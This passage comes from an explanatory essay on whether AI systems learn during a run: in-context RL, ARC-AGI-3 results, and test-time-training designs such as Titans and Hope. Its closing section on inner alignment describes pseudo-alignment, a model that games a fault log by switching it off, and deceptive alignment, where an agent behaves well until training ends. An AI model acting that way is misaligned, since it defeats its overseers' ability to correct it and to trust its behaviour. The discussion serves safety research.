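An online essay, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, offers a much simpler explanation. Tasks in the Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, and the goal stays in place throughout a run. A transformer can succeed by returning to where an earlier attempt ended in reward, or wandering around if none did. This would explain why a few attempts of context were enough, and why imitating experts failed. Every expert attempt ends in reward, so the data contain no examples of what to do without it.

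That the transformer learned faster than the original method also suggests that it wasn't copying that method step by step. Laskin and colleagues attribute the speed to how they recorded the histories. Most of the original algorithms ran many copies in parallel and learned from all of them, so the history of any one copy shows rapid progress. In an experiment with a single copy, the team kept only every tenth attempt. In both cases, the transformer learned to improve in large steps where the original had made many small updates.

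### A million updates with fixed weights

Byrnes considers this kind of imitation in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer then plays on by itself with its weights frozen. He asks whether it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, until it played far better than the Q-network ever had and in ways it had never seen.

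Byrnes's answer is no, because a deep Q-network improves through millions of changes to its weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce their effect in its activations alone. He thinks this is impossible in practice, even with all 10 million moves in the context window. When a reader asked whether 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as GPT-4.5 would help, Byrnes said it would not, because many of the updates have to happen in sequence.

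To learn new tasks in the maze experiment, the transformer only had to remember where the platform was, so its success after imitating a deep Q-network is not a clear counterexample. In the discussion below *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, the essay's author estimates that the transformer's context covered one or two attempts, far too few to contain a long history of updates.

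Byrnes believes that researchers in this area confuse teaching a student how to do a task with teaching it how to learn. Suppose someone watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat the last enemy in a video game, and then does it in five minutes. That person has learned the enemy's weak point, but hasn't become a better learner. As an easy test, Byrnes proposed to stop recording the teacher long before it has finished improving and see whether the student goes on to do better than anything in its training data. He found no such result in the papers readers sent him, and concluded that nobody had demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning in the sense that matters.

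One of those papers was *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. The reader who cited it pointed to a graph in which the student improves much faster than its teacher. Byrnes replied that the student had probably trained on later stages of the teacher's history, which the graph doesn't show, and the reader accepted this. The reader also cited OmniRL, an agent that trains on randomly generated environments and then adapts to standard benchmark tasks it has never seen. It gives up some performance for this flexibility and doesn't beat good agents trained specifically for those benchmarks.

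Byrnes's explanation fits less easily with another experiment by Laskin and colleagues, which used a ten-armed bandit. The best rewards were on odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and on even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. A transformer that had only learned which arms usually gave the best rewards would have done badly. This one did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it must have learned something about how to explore. But that algorithm is very simple, and needs little more than a count and an average for each arm.

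AdA is the best evidence against Byrnes's argument. Nobody showed it how to solve the test tasks, yet it found solutions and then refined them. It also exposes a gap in the Breakout argument, because a fixed network doesn't have to reproduce a million small updates if it can learn the same thing in a few large steps. Another reader of Byrnes's essay similarly argued that an approximation of the teacher's algorithm would be enough if it kept working over longer periods. AdA's runs lasted only minutes, so they don't show whether such shortcuts exist for things that take people months to learn.

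### Exploration in a language model

AdA could learn quickly but had no broad knowledge. Language models have that knowledge, but according to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), they don't explore reliably without a lot of help. The paper introduces LaMer, a method that follows the work of Duan and Wang by training a language model across many related environments.

The researchers applied LaMer to Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion weights. They tested the model on the puzzle games Sokoban and Minesweeper, a simulated online shop and a set of household tasks described in text. LaMer beat both prompting and ordinary reinforcement learning on all four. This suggests that meta-learning can teach a model that already knows a great deal to explore better.

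It is weaker evidence about learning unfamiliar tasks, because Qwen3-4B's training data probably included many descriptions of Minesweeper and Sokoban, and ordinary knowledge helps a lot with tasks in a kitchen or a shop. One reader of Byrnes's essay expected stored knowledge to cover less of what models need as developers train them on longer tasks, which would put more pressure on the models to learn during a task.

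### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed a benchmark in which stored knowledge would help as little as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its 135 games, of which 110 are private. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the difference between inside and outside.

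Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. Designers checked that two games were different by asking whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also used random play to reject levels that a player could pass by luck.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 115%. (The formula in the benchmark's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but *VISTA* (2026) gives the version in the official scorer.) An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower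 the score.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15, so an AI that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, h is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

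### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation uses these 55 games to test commercial models. In July, ARC Prize's report *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's newer model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

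The early scores probably understated what the models could learn. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.40% at the release. But *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, with short strings in place of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being given the rules. The text versions did not reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly, so they may also have been easier. Still, a model that could not discover hidden rules would have failed them too.

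Astra's two scores come from two harnesses, the software that passes each new frame to the model and sends its action back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it also preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and uses compaction, which replaces a conversation that gets too long with a summary.

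| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. Many reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

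### What the model keeps between moves

Astra had the same weights and played the same games under both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what it could use from earlier in the run. The comparison therefore tests run-time memory, although it wasn't designed to.

OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. One late level in the public games takes a person about 50 actions, so the model could lose the start of a level before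 reaching the end.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but the Duke University team that worked with ARC Prize before the launch had seen something similar. Their harness let a model write Python code to search its own history. Using this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

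Better memory doesn't fully explain Astra's success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help but scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games on which Astra scored 99.9%. Astra also seems to make better use of very little memory. Under the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own compact notation. One line could record which cell to click to rotate an object, and another could list the next three changes to a mechanism. ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but less precisely.

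The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game, either directly or through compaction. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

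The Standard harness results partly support Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace new weights, since Astra lost much of what it had worked out when it relied on notes alone. But the Provider Adapter harness didn't change any weights either. It gave the model a longer or better-organised record of its own experience, which was enough for these games.

### Learned during the game or prepared beforehand

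Astra could not have memorised the private games if ARC Prize kept them secret, but it could have trained on thousands of similar ones. During an earlier test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green by its number in ARC tasks, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colour codes. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It warns that a developer could generate millions of such tasks, train a model on the successful solutions and largely remove the need to adapt during the test.

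The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this harder. It also wants its official scores to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark. But commercial models run behind an interface that hides how they work, so outsiders can't rule out such preparation.

The scores with limited memory are evidence that Astra learned during the games. If its weights had already contained the solutions, losing part of the history would have mattered much less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even in a familiar game a player needs memory to keep track of a plan or of something that has moved out of sight.

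An agent's success on a new task can depend on both preparation and learning. AdA learned new tasks within minutes because it had practised on tasks from a pool of billions, but this practice didn't give it the answers. Its score on the first attempt measured preparation, and its improvement over later attempts measured learning. ARC-AGI-3 scores only a first encounter with each game, so its score combines the two. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as an advance in how efficiently a model learns. The result could also partly reflect Astra's far greater experience of puzzles than the human testers had.

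Byrnes would probably object to calling this learning. When a reader pointed out that models can do eight-hour programming tasks in codebases they haven't seen, he replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do this by recombining familiar ideas. The same could apply to ARC-AGI-3, since its designers restricted the games to ideas that any player already has. A player has to discover that a certain click rotates a certain shape, but doesn't need a new concept of rotation. Later levels build on earlier ones, but only over a few steps, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

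The games are also short. Human testers spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt, and the designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes. Both times are longer than the minute of human thought that Byrnes was willing to grant future language models, but much shorter than the weeks a student might spend on linear algebra.

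## Systems that change their weights during the run

Many of the difficulties Byrnes foresaw for a model with a textbook come from its fixed weights. He expected engineers to avoid them by leaving the learning rule on while people used the system, as in his Case 1. He used the brain as his template in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, arguing that a person whose brain stopped changing would be like an amnesiac, because even following a conversation means constantly updating what one knows.

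In the comments, Byrnes described two memory stores in the brain. The hippocampus memorises an event after a single exposure but doesn't organise what it stores. The brain replays these memories and gradually moves the relevant parts to the neocortex, which holds a much larger and more structured model of the world. Since the end of 2024, researchers have built several language models that similarly combine parts that change quickly with parts that change slowly or not at all. The designs differ in which weights change and how much of the learning rule is hand-written.

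### Titans: a memory updated on surprising input

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) restricts a transformer's attention to a short stretch of recent text and adds a small network to store information from the rest. The network stores this information in its own weights, which change as the system reads.

For each token, the system computes a key and a value, much as attention does. It feeds the key to the memory network and takes a gradient descent step to reduce the squared error between the network's output and the value. An input that is surprising given what the memory already holds produces a large error, and so a large change to the network's weights.

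Suppose the memory has a single weight, which starts at 0 and multiplies the key. A token has key 1 and value 4. The memory outputs 0, so the squared error is 16 and its gradient is −8. With a step size of 0.25, the weight rises to 2. If the same pair appears again, the output is 2, the gradient is −4 and the weight rises only to 3. A pair that the memory already reproduces perfectly would leave the weight unchanged.

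Behrouz and colleagues also used momentum, which carries part of the last change into the next one, because the text just after a surprising moment may be worth remembering too. A forgetting gate shrinks the old weights before each update. A gate of 0.1 would reduce a weight of 3 to 2.7, and a gate of 1 would erase the memory completely.

One version of Titans reads text one segment at a time. It uses each segment to query the memory, places the results in front of the segment and runs attention over both. It then uses the output to update the memory.

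People wrote the update formula by hand, but outer training determined what the system stores. Training set how the system turns a token into a key and a value, and how the step size, momentum and forgetting depend on the token.

The largest version had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. On a set of language and common-sense tests, the best versions averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size and 51.4% for the strongest competing hybrid. The advantage was much larger when models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The version that processes text in segments succeeded at least 95% of the time on each of the three forms of this test, while three other models that compress their input scored zero on the hardest form. Removing the forgetting gate lowered the memory network's accuracy on long texts from 93% to 86%.

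Finding a hidden item tests recall, which is much easier than learning a subject. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later memory of this kind, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because typically no skill carries over once the system clears the memory. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that Titans was difficult to reproduce because its code was missing and several design choices were unclear.

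### Training on the text being read

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) keep training the language model itself on the text it is reading, instead of using a separate memory. The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction.

The system reads about 1,000 tokens and takes one gradient step on the model's average error in predicting them. It then reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. A 128,000-token textbook would produce 128 updates. Attention reaches back 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use recent text directly before the weights have been updated on it.

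Each block of a transformer pairs an attention layer with a feed-forward layer, and the system updates only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in outer training.

Ordinary training produces weights that are meant to stay fixed, so they may not be a good starting point for further learning. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights to suit later updates. For each training sequence, their procedure goes through the text and updates the model exactly as it would in use. It then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error over the whole sequence, accounting for their effect on every later update.

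A small experiment shows how much this preparation matters. The researchers removed attention from a transformer, so it could predict each token only from the one before it. When the starting weights came from ordinary training, updating them during the run helped only slightly. With specially trained starting weights, the same update rule performed almost as well as full attention. The success of a hand-written rule can therefore come mostly from outer training.

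The largest models had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, the system gained as much from longer text as a transformer with full attention, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress text into a working state of fixed size, gained less. At 128,000 tokens, the system was 2.7 times faster than full attention, which has to search a growing cache.

The choice of objective also affected the loss. In models with 760 million weights, Tandon and colleagues started with an objective like the one in Titans, where a layer learns to reproduce values from keys. Replacing it with next-token prediction lowered the loss from 2.819 to 2.806. This drop of 0.013 is well above 0.001, a difference they regard as too small to be significant.

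This design partly answers Byrnes's argument about linear algebra. The system also trains on its own output after every 1,000 tokens it writes, so a conclusion the model works out in writing can change how it processes the next chapter. Byrnes thought notes alone could not do this. However, the updates don't change the first three-quarters of the blocks, so they can't add a new concept to the early layers if it is needed there. A lower average loss doesn't show that a model has formed new concepts either, because the loss can also fall when the model picks up an author's names, phrases and style.

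### Hope: parts that change at different rates

Nested Learning, a later theory from the Titans team, treats a model as a set of learning processes running at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a standard transformer has only the two extremes, since attention adapts to every new token and the weights never change in use. The team's design, Hope, adds speeds in between.

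It does this with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. Each block keeps its weights fixed for a certain number of tokens, collects the update signal from all those tokens, and then changes once. If three blocks had intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, a 128,000-token textbook would change them 128 times, 12 times and once. The fast block could adapt to the current chapter, while the slow one would be much harder to overwrite.

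The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a more flexible form of the Titans memory. In Titans, the rules for making keys and values and for setting the update strength stay fixed after outer training. In Hope, further memory networks produce the keys, values and update strengths. These networks also change during the run, so the system can revise part of its own learning method as it reads.

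In the experiments closest to current systems, the team kept the standard attention of a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, replaced its feed-forward layers with the new chain of blocks, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, models learned to translate two languages with few speakers, first Manchu and then Kalamang, the language of the grammar-book test. With ordinary in-context learning, models lost much of their ability in the first language once the second was added. Each extra level of blocks restored some of that ability, and with three levels the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

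This is encouraging evidence that slower weights can protect what a model learned earlier in a run. It is less informative about open-ended learning, because Kalamang doesn't build on Manchu. The models may also have learned mostly from example sentences, as in the earlier Kalamang tests. Remembering two sets of examples is easier than using one new theory to understand another.

The team also trained the full version of Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Hope beat transformers on standard language tests but was worse at recalling details from short texts. After fine-tuning, it scored above 90% on questions that required combining facts scattered over 10 million tokens. The slowest blocks needed that fine-tuning to adapt to the task, so the result doesn't come only from learning within the run.

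### Doc-to-LoRA: a network that computes the weight change

The systems above learn by taking gradient steps as they read. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a second network to read a document and output a change to the language model's weights. The model can then use the content without keeping the document in its context window.

The second network can change all the weights in a matrix without outputting a new value for each one. A standard way to do this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which describes a large change with few numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, for instance one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows. Together these contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original matrix. This restricts the kinds of change that are possible, but it makes the output small enough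 for a network to produce.

With this design, a document needs processing only once, and many later runs can share the result. But the second network's weights are fixed while it reads, so it may have the same difficulty with a new science that Byrnes predicted for an ordinary language model. If it can't work out what an eigenvector is from the textbook, it is unlikely to produce weights that let another model understand eigenvectors.

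### Catastrophic forgetting

Networks store many things in the same weights, so learning something new can damage what they learned earlier. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. In the single-weight memory, returning value 4 for key 1 requires a weight of 4. If the memory then learns to return 2 for key 2, its weight has to fall to 1, and it will return 1 instead of 4 for key 1. A larger network can usually find weights that fit both pairs, but training only on the new pair doesn't favour those weights.

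All these designs have some protection for old knowledge. Titans stores new material in a separate network, Tandon and colleagues keep a fixed layer beside each one that changes, and Hope has slow blocks. Clearing the changes at the end of the run also removes any damage, but it erases what the system learned too. A system that kept its changes for months would have to preserve old knowledge through thousands of updates, which is much harder than preserving it through one long document.

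A system also sometimes needs to replace old knowledge. If a company gets a new chief executive, the system should update that fact and leave nearly everything else alone. It therefore has to distinguish knowledge that is out of date from knowledge that is merely absent from the latest text.

### Eight ways of updating one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, mostly under the same conditions. The model goes through a series of stages, and each method can update it in its own way between stages.

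GEPA and ACE do not change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a set of notes. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT is fine-tuning with the model's previous version as a teacher, which discourages large changes. GRPO and SDPO are reinforcement learning methods. GRPO compares several attempts at each question and rewards the better ones, and SDPO learns from preferences between answers generated by the model's previous version.

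The other two methods compress text. Cartridges trains a small add-on while the main model stays fixed. In-place TTT, a form of test-time training, changes some of the model's weights for each input and then resets them.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the model on every stage after each update. If it scored 70% on financial questions just after learning them and 50% after a later stage on biology, it had lost 20 points. They also measured whether earlier stages prepared the model for material it had not reached yet.

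| What changed between stages | More successful methods | Less successful methods |
|---|---|---|
| The task, from using tools to finance to biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Some facts, in monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO | SDFT, SDPO |
| The economy, in company reports from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA, ACE |

GEPA improved the model's financial answers by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

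SDFT did badly on the changing facts. The researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and others that had stayed the same, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by F1, which combines accuracy and completeness. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Its teacher still gave the old answers, and the compromise between old and new answers damaged facts that should have stayed the same. The researchers call this kind of updating failure "catastrophic memorizing". GEPA learned the most new facts, reaching 0.24 on them, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points out of 100 without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

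For the company reports, the model had to predict whether a share price would rise in the next 30 days. Any single report provides weak evidence, and GRPO often reinforced wrong answers because its rewards were noisy. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. The rise is limited evidence that the model improved, because fewer later years remain as training moves forward, and those years may be easier to predict.

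The study also tested agents on chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Each step depended on the previous ones. On chains of three steps, notes from ACE raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but the rate was only 6.7% on chains of ten. The two methods ran on different models, so these figures can't show which is better.

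The results give Byrnes some support, since revised instructions were often a poor substitute for new weights. But no method, including changing the weights, did well everywhere. The study provides little evidence about learning within one run, because most of its weight updates took place between stages. In-place TTT does update during use, but it starts afresh with each input, so it couldn't have accumulated knowledge across stages. The researchers warn that larger models, or models that write out their reasoning, might behave differently.

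Updating between stages is closer to what Rohin Shah expected in his discussion with Byrnes. He imagined a cycle in which developers train a system, let people use it for days or longer, and then train it again. Such a system would keep learning but wouldn't fall under Byrnes's Case 1, because it wouldn't update while working on a problem.

### Between Case 1 and Case 5

A system that changes its own weights belongs in Case 1 or Case 5 depending on where its update rule came from. The recent designs are hard to classify because part of the rule is written by people and part comes from outer training.

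| Design | What changes during use | What people wrote | What outer training supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks | Gradient steps on next-token prediction | The starting weights |
| Titans | A separate memory network | Gradient steps with momentum and forgetting | Keys, values and the strength of each update |
| Hope | Almost all the weights | The form and timing of the updates | The starting state of networks that help control the updates |
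| Doc-to-LoRA | A compact addition to the weights | The form of the addition | The network that computes it |

The system by Tandon and colleagues is closest to Case 1. It has the same objective in training and in use, and its engineers can write down the update rule. Even in this system, the rule works well only with starting weights that outer training prepared for it.

Titans is a little further from Case 1 because outer training improves its predictions of text, while its memory learns by a different method, matching keys with values. Byrnes thought Case 5 would require a second solution. In Titans, people wrote most of that solution, and outer training only had to tune it.

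Hope gives outer training more influence over how the model learns during the run. Doc-to-LoRA comes closest to Case 5, since no person wrote the rule that turns a sentence into a change of weights. But people chose what kind of change the network could make and trained it to make such changes, so they would not be surprised to find a learning method inside it.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay expected meta-learning to produce the update rule, but would have moved somewhat towards Byrnes's view if continuing ordinary gradient descent in smaller steps was enough. The designs so far combine the two approaches. Most still use gradient descent, but outer training prepares the weights or controls the updates.

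The difference between changing weights and changing activations is also not sharp. In the earlier regression example, linear attention predicted an output for 3 by comparing it with each stored example. It can also make this prediction by multiplying each key by its value as the examples arrive and adding up the products. That gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, or 1.0 after scaling by 0.1, and multiplying by 3 gives 3.0. The stored 1.0 is the rule that one step of gradient descent would have found. An engineer could call it an activation, because the network computes it during the run, or a weight, because it multiplies later inputs. Tandon and colleagues note that linear attention is a special case of a memory that learns by gradient steps.

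Byrnes's argument therefore requires both that a transformer's weights are fixed and that the parts that do change are too small, or affect too little of the network's processing, to support new concepts that build on each other over many steps. These designs change more of the network than a standard transformer does, but none of the experiments described here has tested them on a subject with such concepts.

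### The cost of separate weights for each user

Companies serve language models cheaply by processing many users' requests together. The server loads one set of weights and applies it to the whole batch. If each user's weights have changed differently, the server has to load and apply separate weights for each user, at least for the parts that changed.

In Titans, only the memory network differs between users, so the server has to store each user's memory and its momentum, which is the same size. Storage is a bigger problem for Hope, because almost all its weights can change. A full copy of a model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. The updates also add computation, because the system has to calculate gradients while it reads.

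One advantage of separate weights is that, unlike a transformer's cache, they don't grow as the history gets longer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the method will appear first where many people can share an update or where a customer will pay for it. For example, a company could maintain a model that keeps learning from its code and internal documents, and let all its employees use it. However, the model would no longer be quite the one its developer had tested.

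The same essay, written in 2026, states that no frontier model could yet learn by changing its weights in use. The memory features in Claude and ChatGPT summarise earlier conversations and place the summary in the context window. GPT-6 Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 through better memory, but its weights stayed the same, so it is not a counterexample. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as something that future Gemini models could incorporate, but he did not announce that they would. Commercial developers disclose little about how their models work, so the essay's statement can't be assumed to hold for the whole year.

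## What learning during a run means for inner alignment

If learning during a run changes only what a model knows, the main risk is that it learns something false. Inner alignment adds the concern that a trained model may pursue an objective nobody chose and use what it learns during the run to do so. This applies only to models that have objectives, and an inner learner need not have one.

### Search and control

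Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A network does mesa-search if it generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them and picks the one that scores best. It does mesa-control if it steers towards a result without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below 19 degrees. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search and an explicit objective, so only mesa-search meets it.

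Demski thought that the recurrent networks trained on bandit tasks made mesa-control look less harmless than the example of a thermostat, which can't plan around a broken boiler. These networks could adapt to new situations whether or not they compared options internally. Such a network might also learn to predict the effects of its actions, even if the outer algorithm only records which actions earned reward. That would bring it closer to the dangerous case, in which what a model knows about the world includes the people who oversee it and how to influence them.

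Rohin Shah didn't find the bandit results surprising. An agent with two slot machines has to look at the payouts to know which is better, just as a program playing Pong has to look at the ball. He considered the results almost no evidence that a network contains a search. But he also expected any intelligent agent to learn as it acts, and he saw a continuous range from simple reactions up to human reasoning. Demski found this view reasonable and became more worried, because he saw no reason AI systems would stop partway along that range.

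Demski used a weather-forecasting model to illustrate part of this range. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the model can learn that as a fixed fact. If long rainy spells are more likely to continue than short ones, it predicts rain more confidently after each wet day, which looks like learning from examples. If the pattern itself keeps changing, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent days. It then starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, though it still doesn't need a preference for rain or sunshine.

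### Fitting a rule and pursuing a goal

Like the weather forecaster, the small transformers that fit a regression by gradient descent in their activations reduce their error only by adjusting their own predictions. An agent that pursued low error as a goal in the world could also try other methods, such as persuading people to send it easier sequences. The regression networks had no way to act on such methods, and the experiments gave no sign that they represented any. The experiments are strong evidence of learning within a run but provide no evidence that a network pursues a goal.

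DeepMind's AdA comes closer because it acts, but it reads its goal from the input at every step. Its success therefore shows that a network can learn how to reach a goal its designers supply. To find out whether training also left a lasting goal in the weights, researchers would have to put the agent in situations where different goals call for different actions and see which outcome it kept bringing about. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the agent was using search or control, because that depends on the calculation inside the network.

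Language models are harder to classify. Demski thought it was spurious to contrast a learner inside a text predictor, as if it only did more text prediction, with a learner inside a reinforcement learning agent, as if only that one pursued rewards. To predict what someone will write next, a model may have to infer what that person is trying to achieve. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning and give them tools. But a model can represent a chess player's goal of winning without having that goal itself.

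### Objectives that agree only during training

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base objective is the criterion that outer training uses, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimiser uses. Programmers write the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is making it match what they want. The inner alignment problem arises because nobody writes the mesa-objective, and outer training keeps whichever one happened to produce good performance.

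Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If a later maze has blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective will go to the furniture, perhaps very competently. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, because the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations.

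Learning during a run matters here because it makes an agent competent in more unfamiliar places. In a strange building that might otherwise confuse it, the agent can learn the layout in a few minutes and find the red furniture wherever it is.

New knowledge can also create a situation in which the training objective and the model's acquired objective lead to different actions. Suppose training rewards a model for reducing faults in a factory, but the model acquires the objective of keeping the number of entries in the fault log low. During training, it could reduce the entries only by getting machines repaired. In a later run, it reads the manual for a new plant and learns how to switch off the log. Its objective hasn't changed, but it can now achieve it without getting machines repaired.

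Hubinger and colleagues expected such proxies to be common because they save computation. A child that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child that wants to avoid pain can skip that calculation. In a more complex environment, a proxy saves more computation and there are more possible proxies. Varied training tasks, which make a network more likely to learn during the run, may therefore also make pseudo-alignment more likely.

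### Two routes to the training objective

With enough varied training, a mesa-optimiser probably has to take full account of the base objective to keep scoring well. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In internalisation, outer training changes the weights until the mesa-objective matches the base objective. In modelling, the system learns what the base objective is and stores it as a fact about the world, while its own objective may stay the same. The information for modelling can come from the input during a run or from the weights, for instance when training teaches a model which tasks to expect without making success at them its goal.

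The difference becomes dangerous if the model's objective extends beyond the current run. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes through a small grid five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. Outer training can change the agent only after the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three. An agent that understood this would behave well until training ended, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

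Deceptive alignment requires that the agent's objective extend across changes to its weights, that the agent know roughly what training is selecting for, and that it expect the threat of correction to end. Learning during a run mainly helps the agent meet the second condition, and it may help with the third. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a model that forecasts technology share prices. Its developers might give it data about current AI research to improve its forecasts, and it could use the same data to work out how it was trained.

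Broad knowledge makes that inference much easier. A network trained only on mazes has no concepts to describe its own training. A Case 5 model would start with a good understanding of how companies train, test and release AI systems, so it would only have to recognise its situation from clues in the input. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that programmers might limit a model's access to such information, but doubted how far this was possible. Keeping it out of the weights would mean filtering the training data, which the developers of talkie found hard to do completely.

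The model may also learn faster than training corrects it. Gradient descent makes a small change after each mistake, whereas a capable inner learner might infer the base objective within one run. If it does so before training has corrected its own objective, it can behave well because that serves the objective it already has, and training then does little to change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues identified memory that survives between runs as an important special case, because the model could then build on its earlier reasoning. A model without such memory would have to repeat the inference in every run, although broad knowledge could make the inference short.

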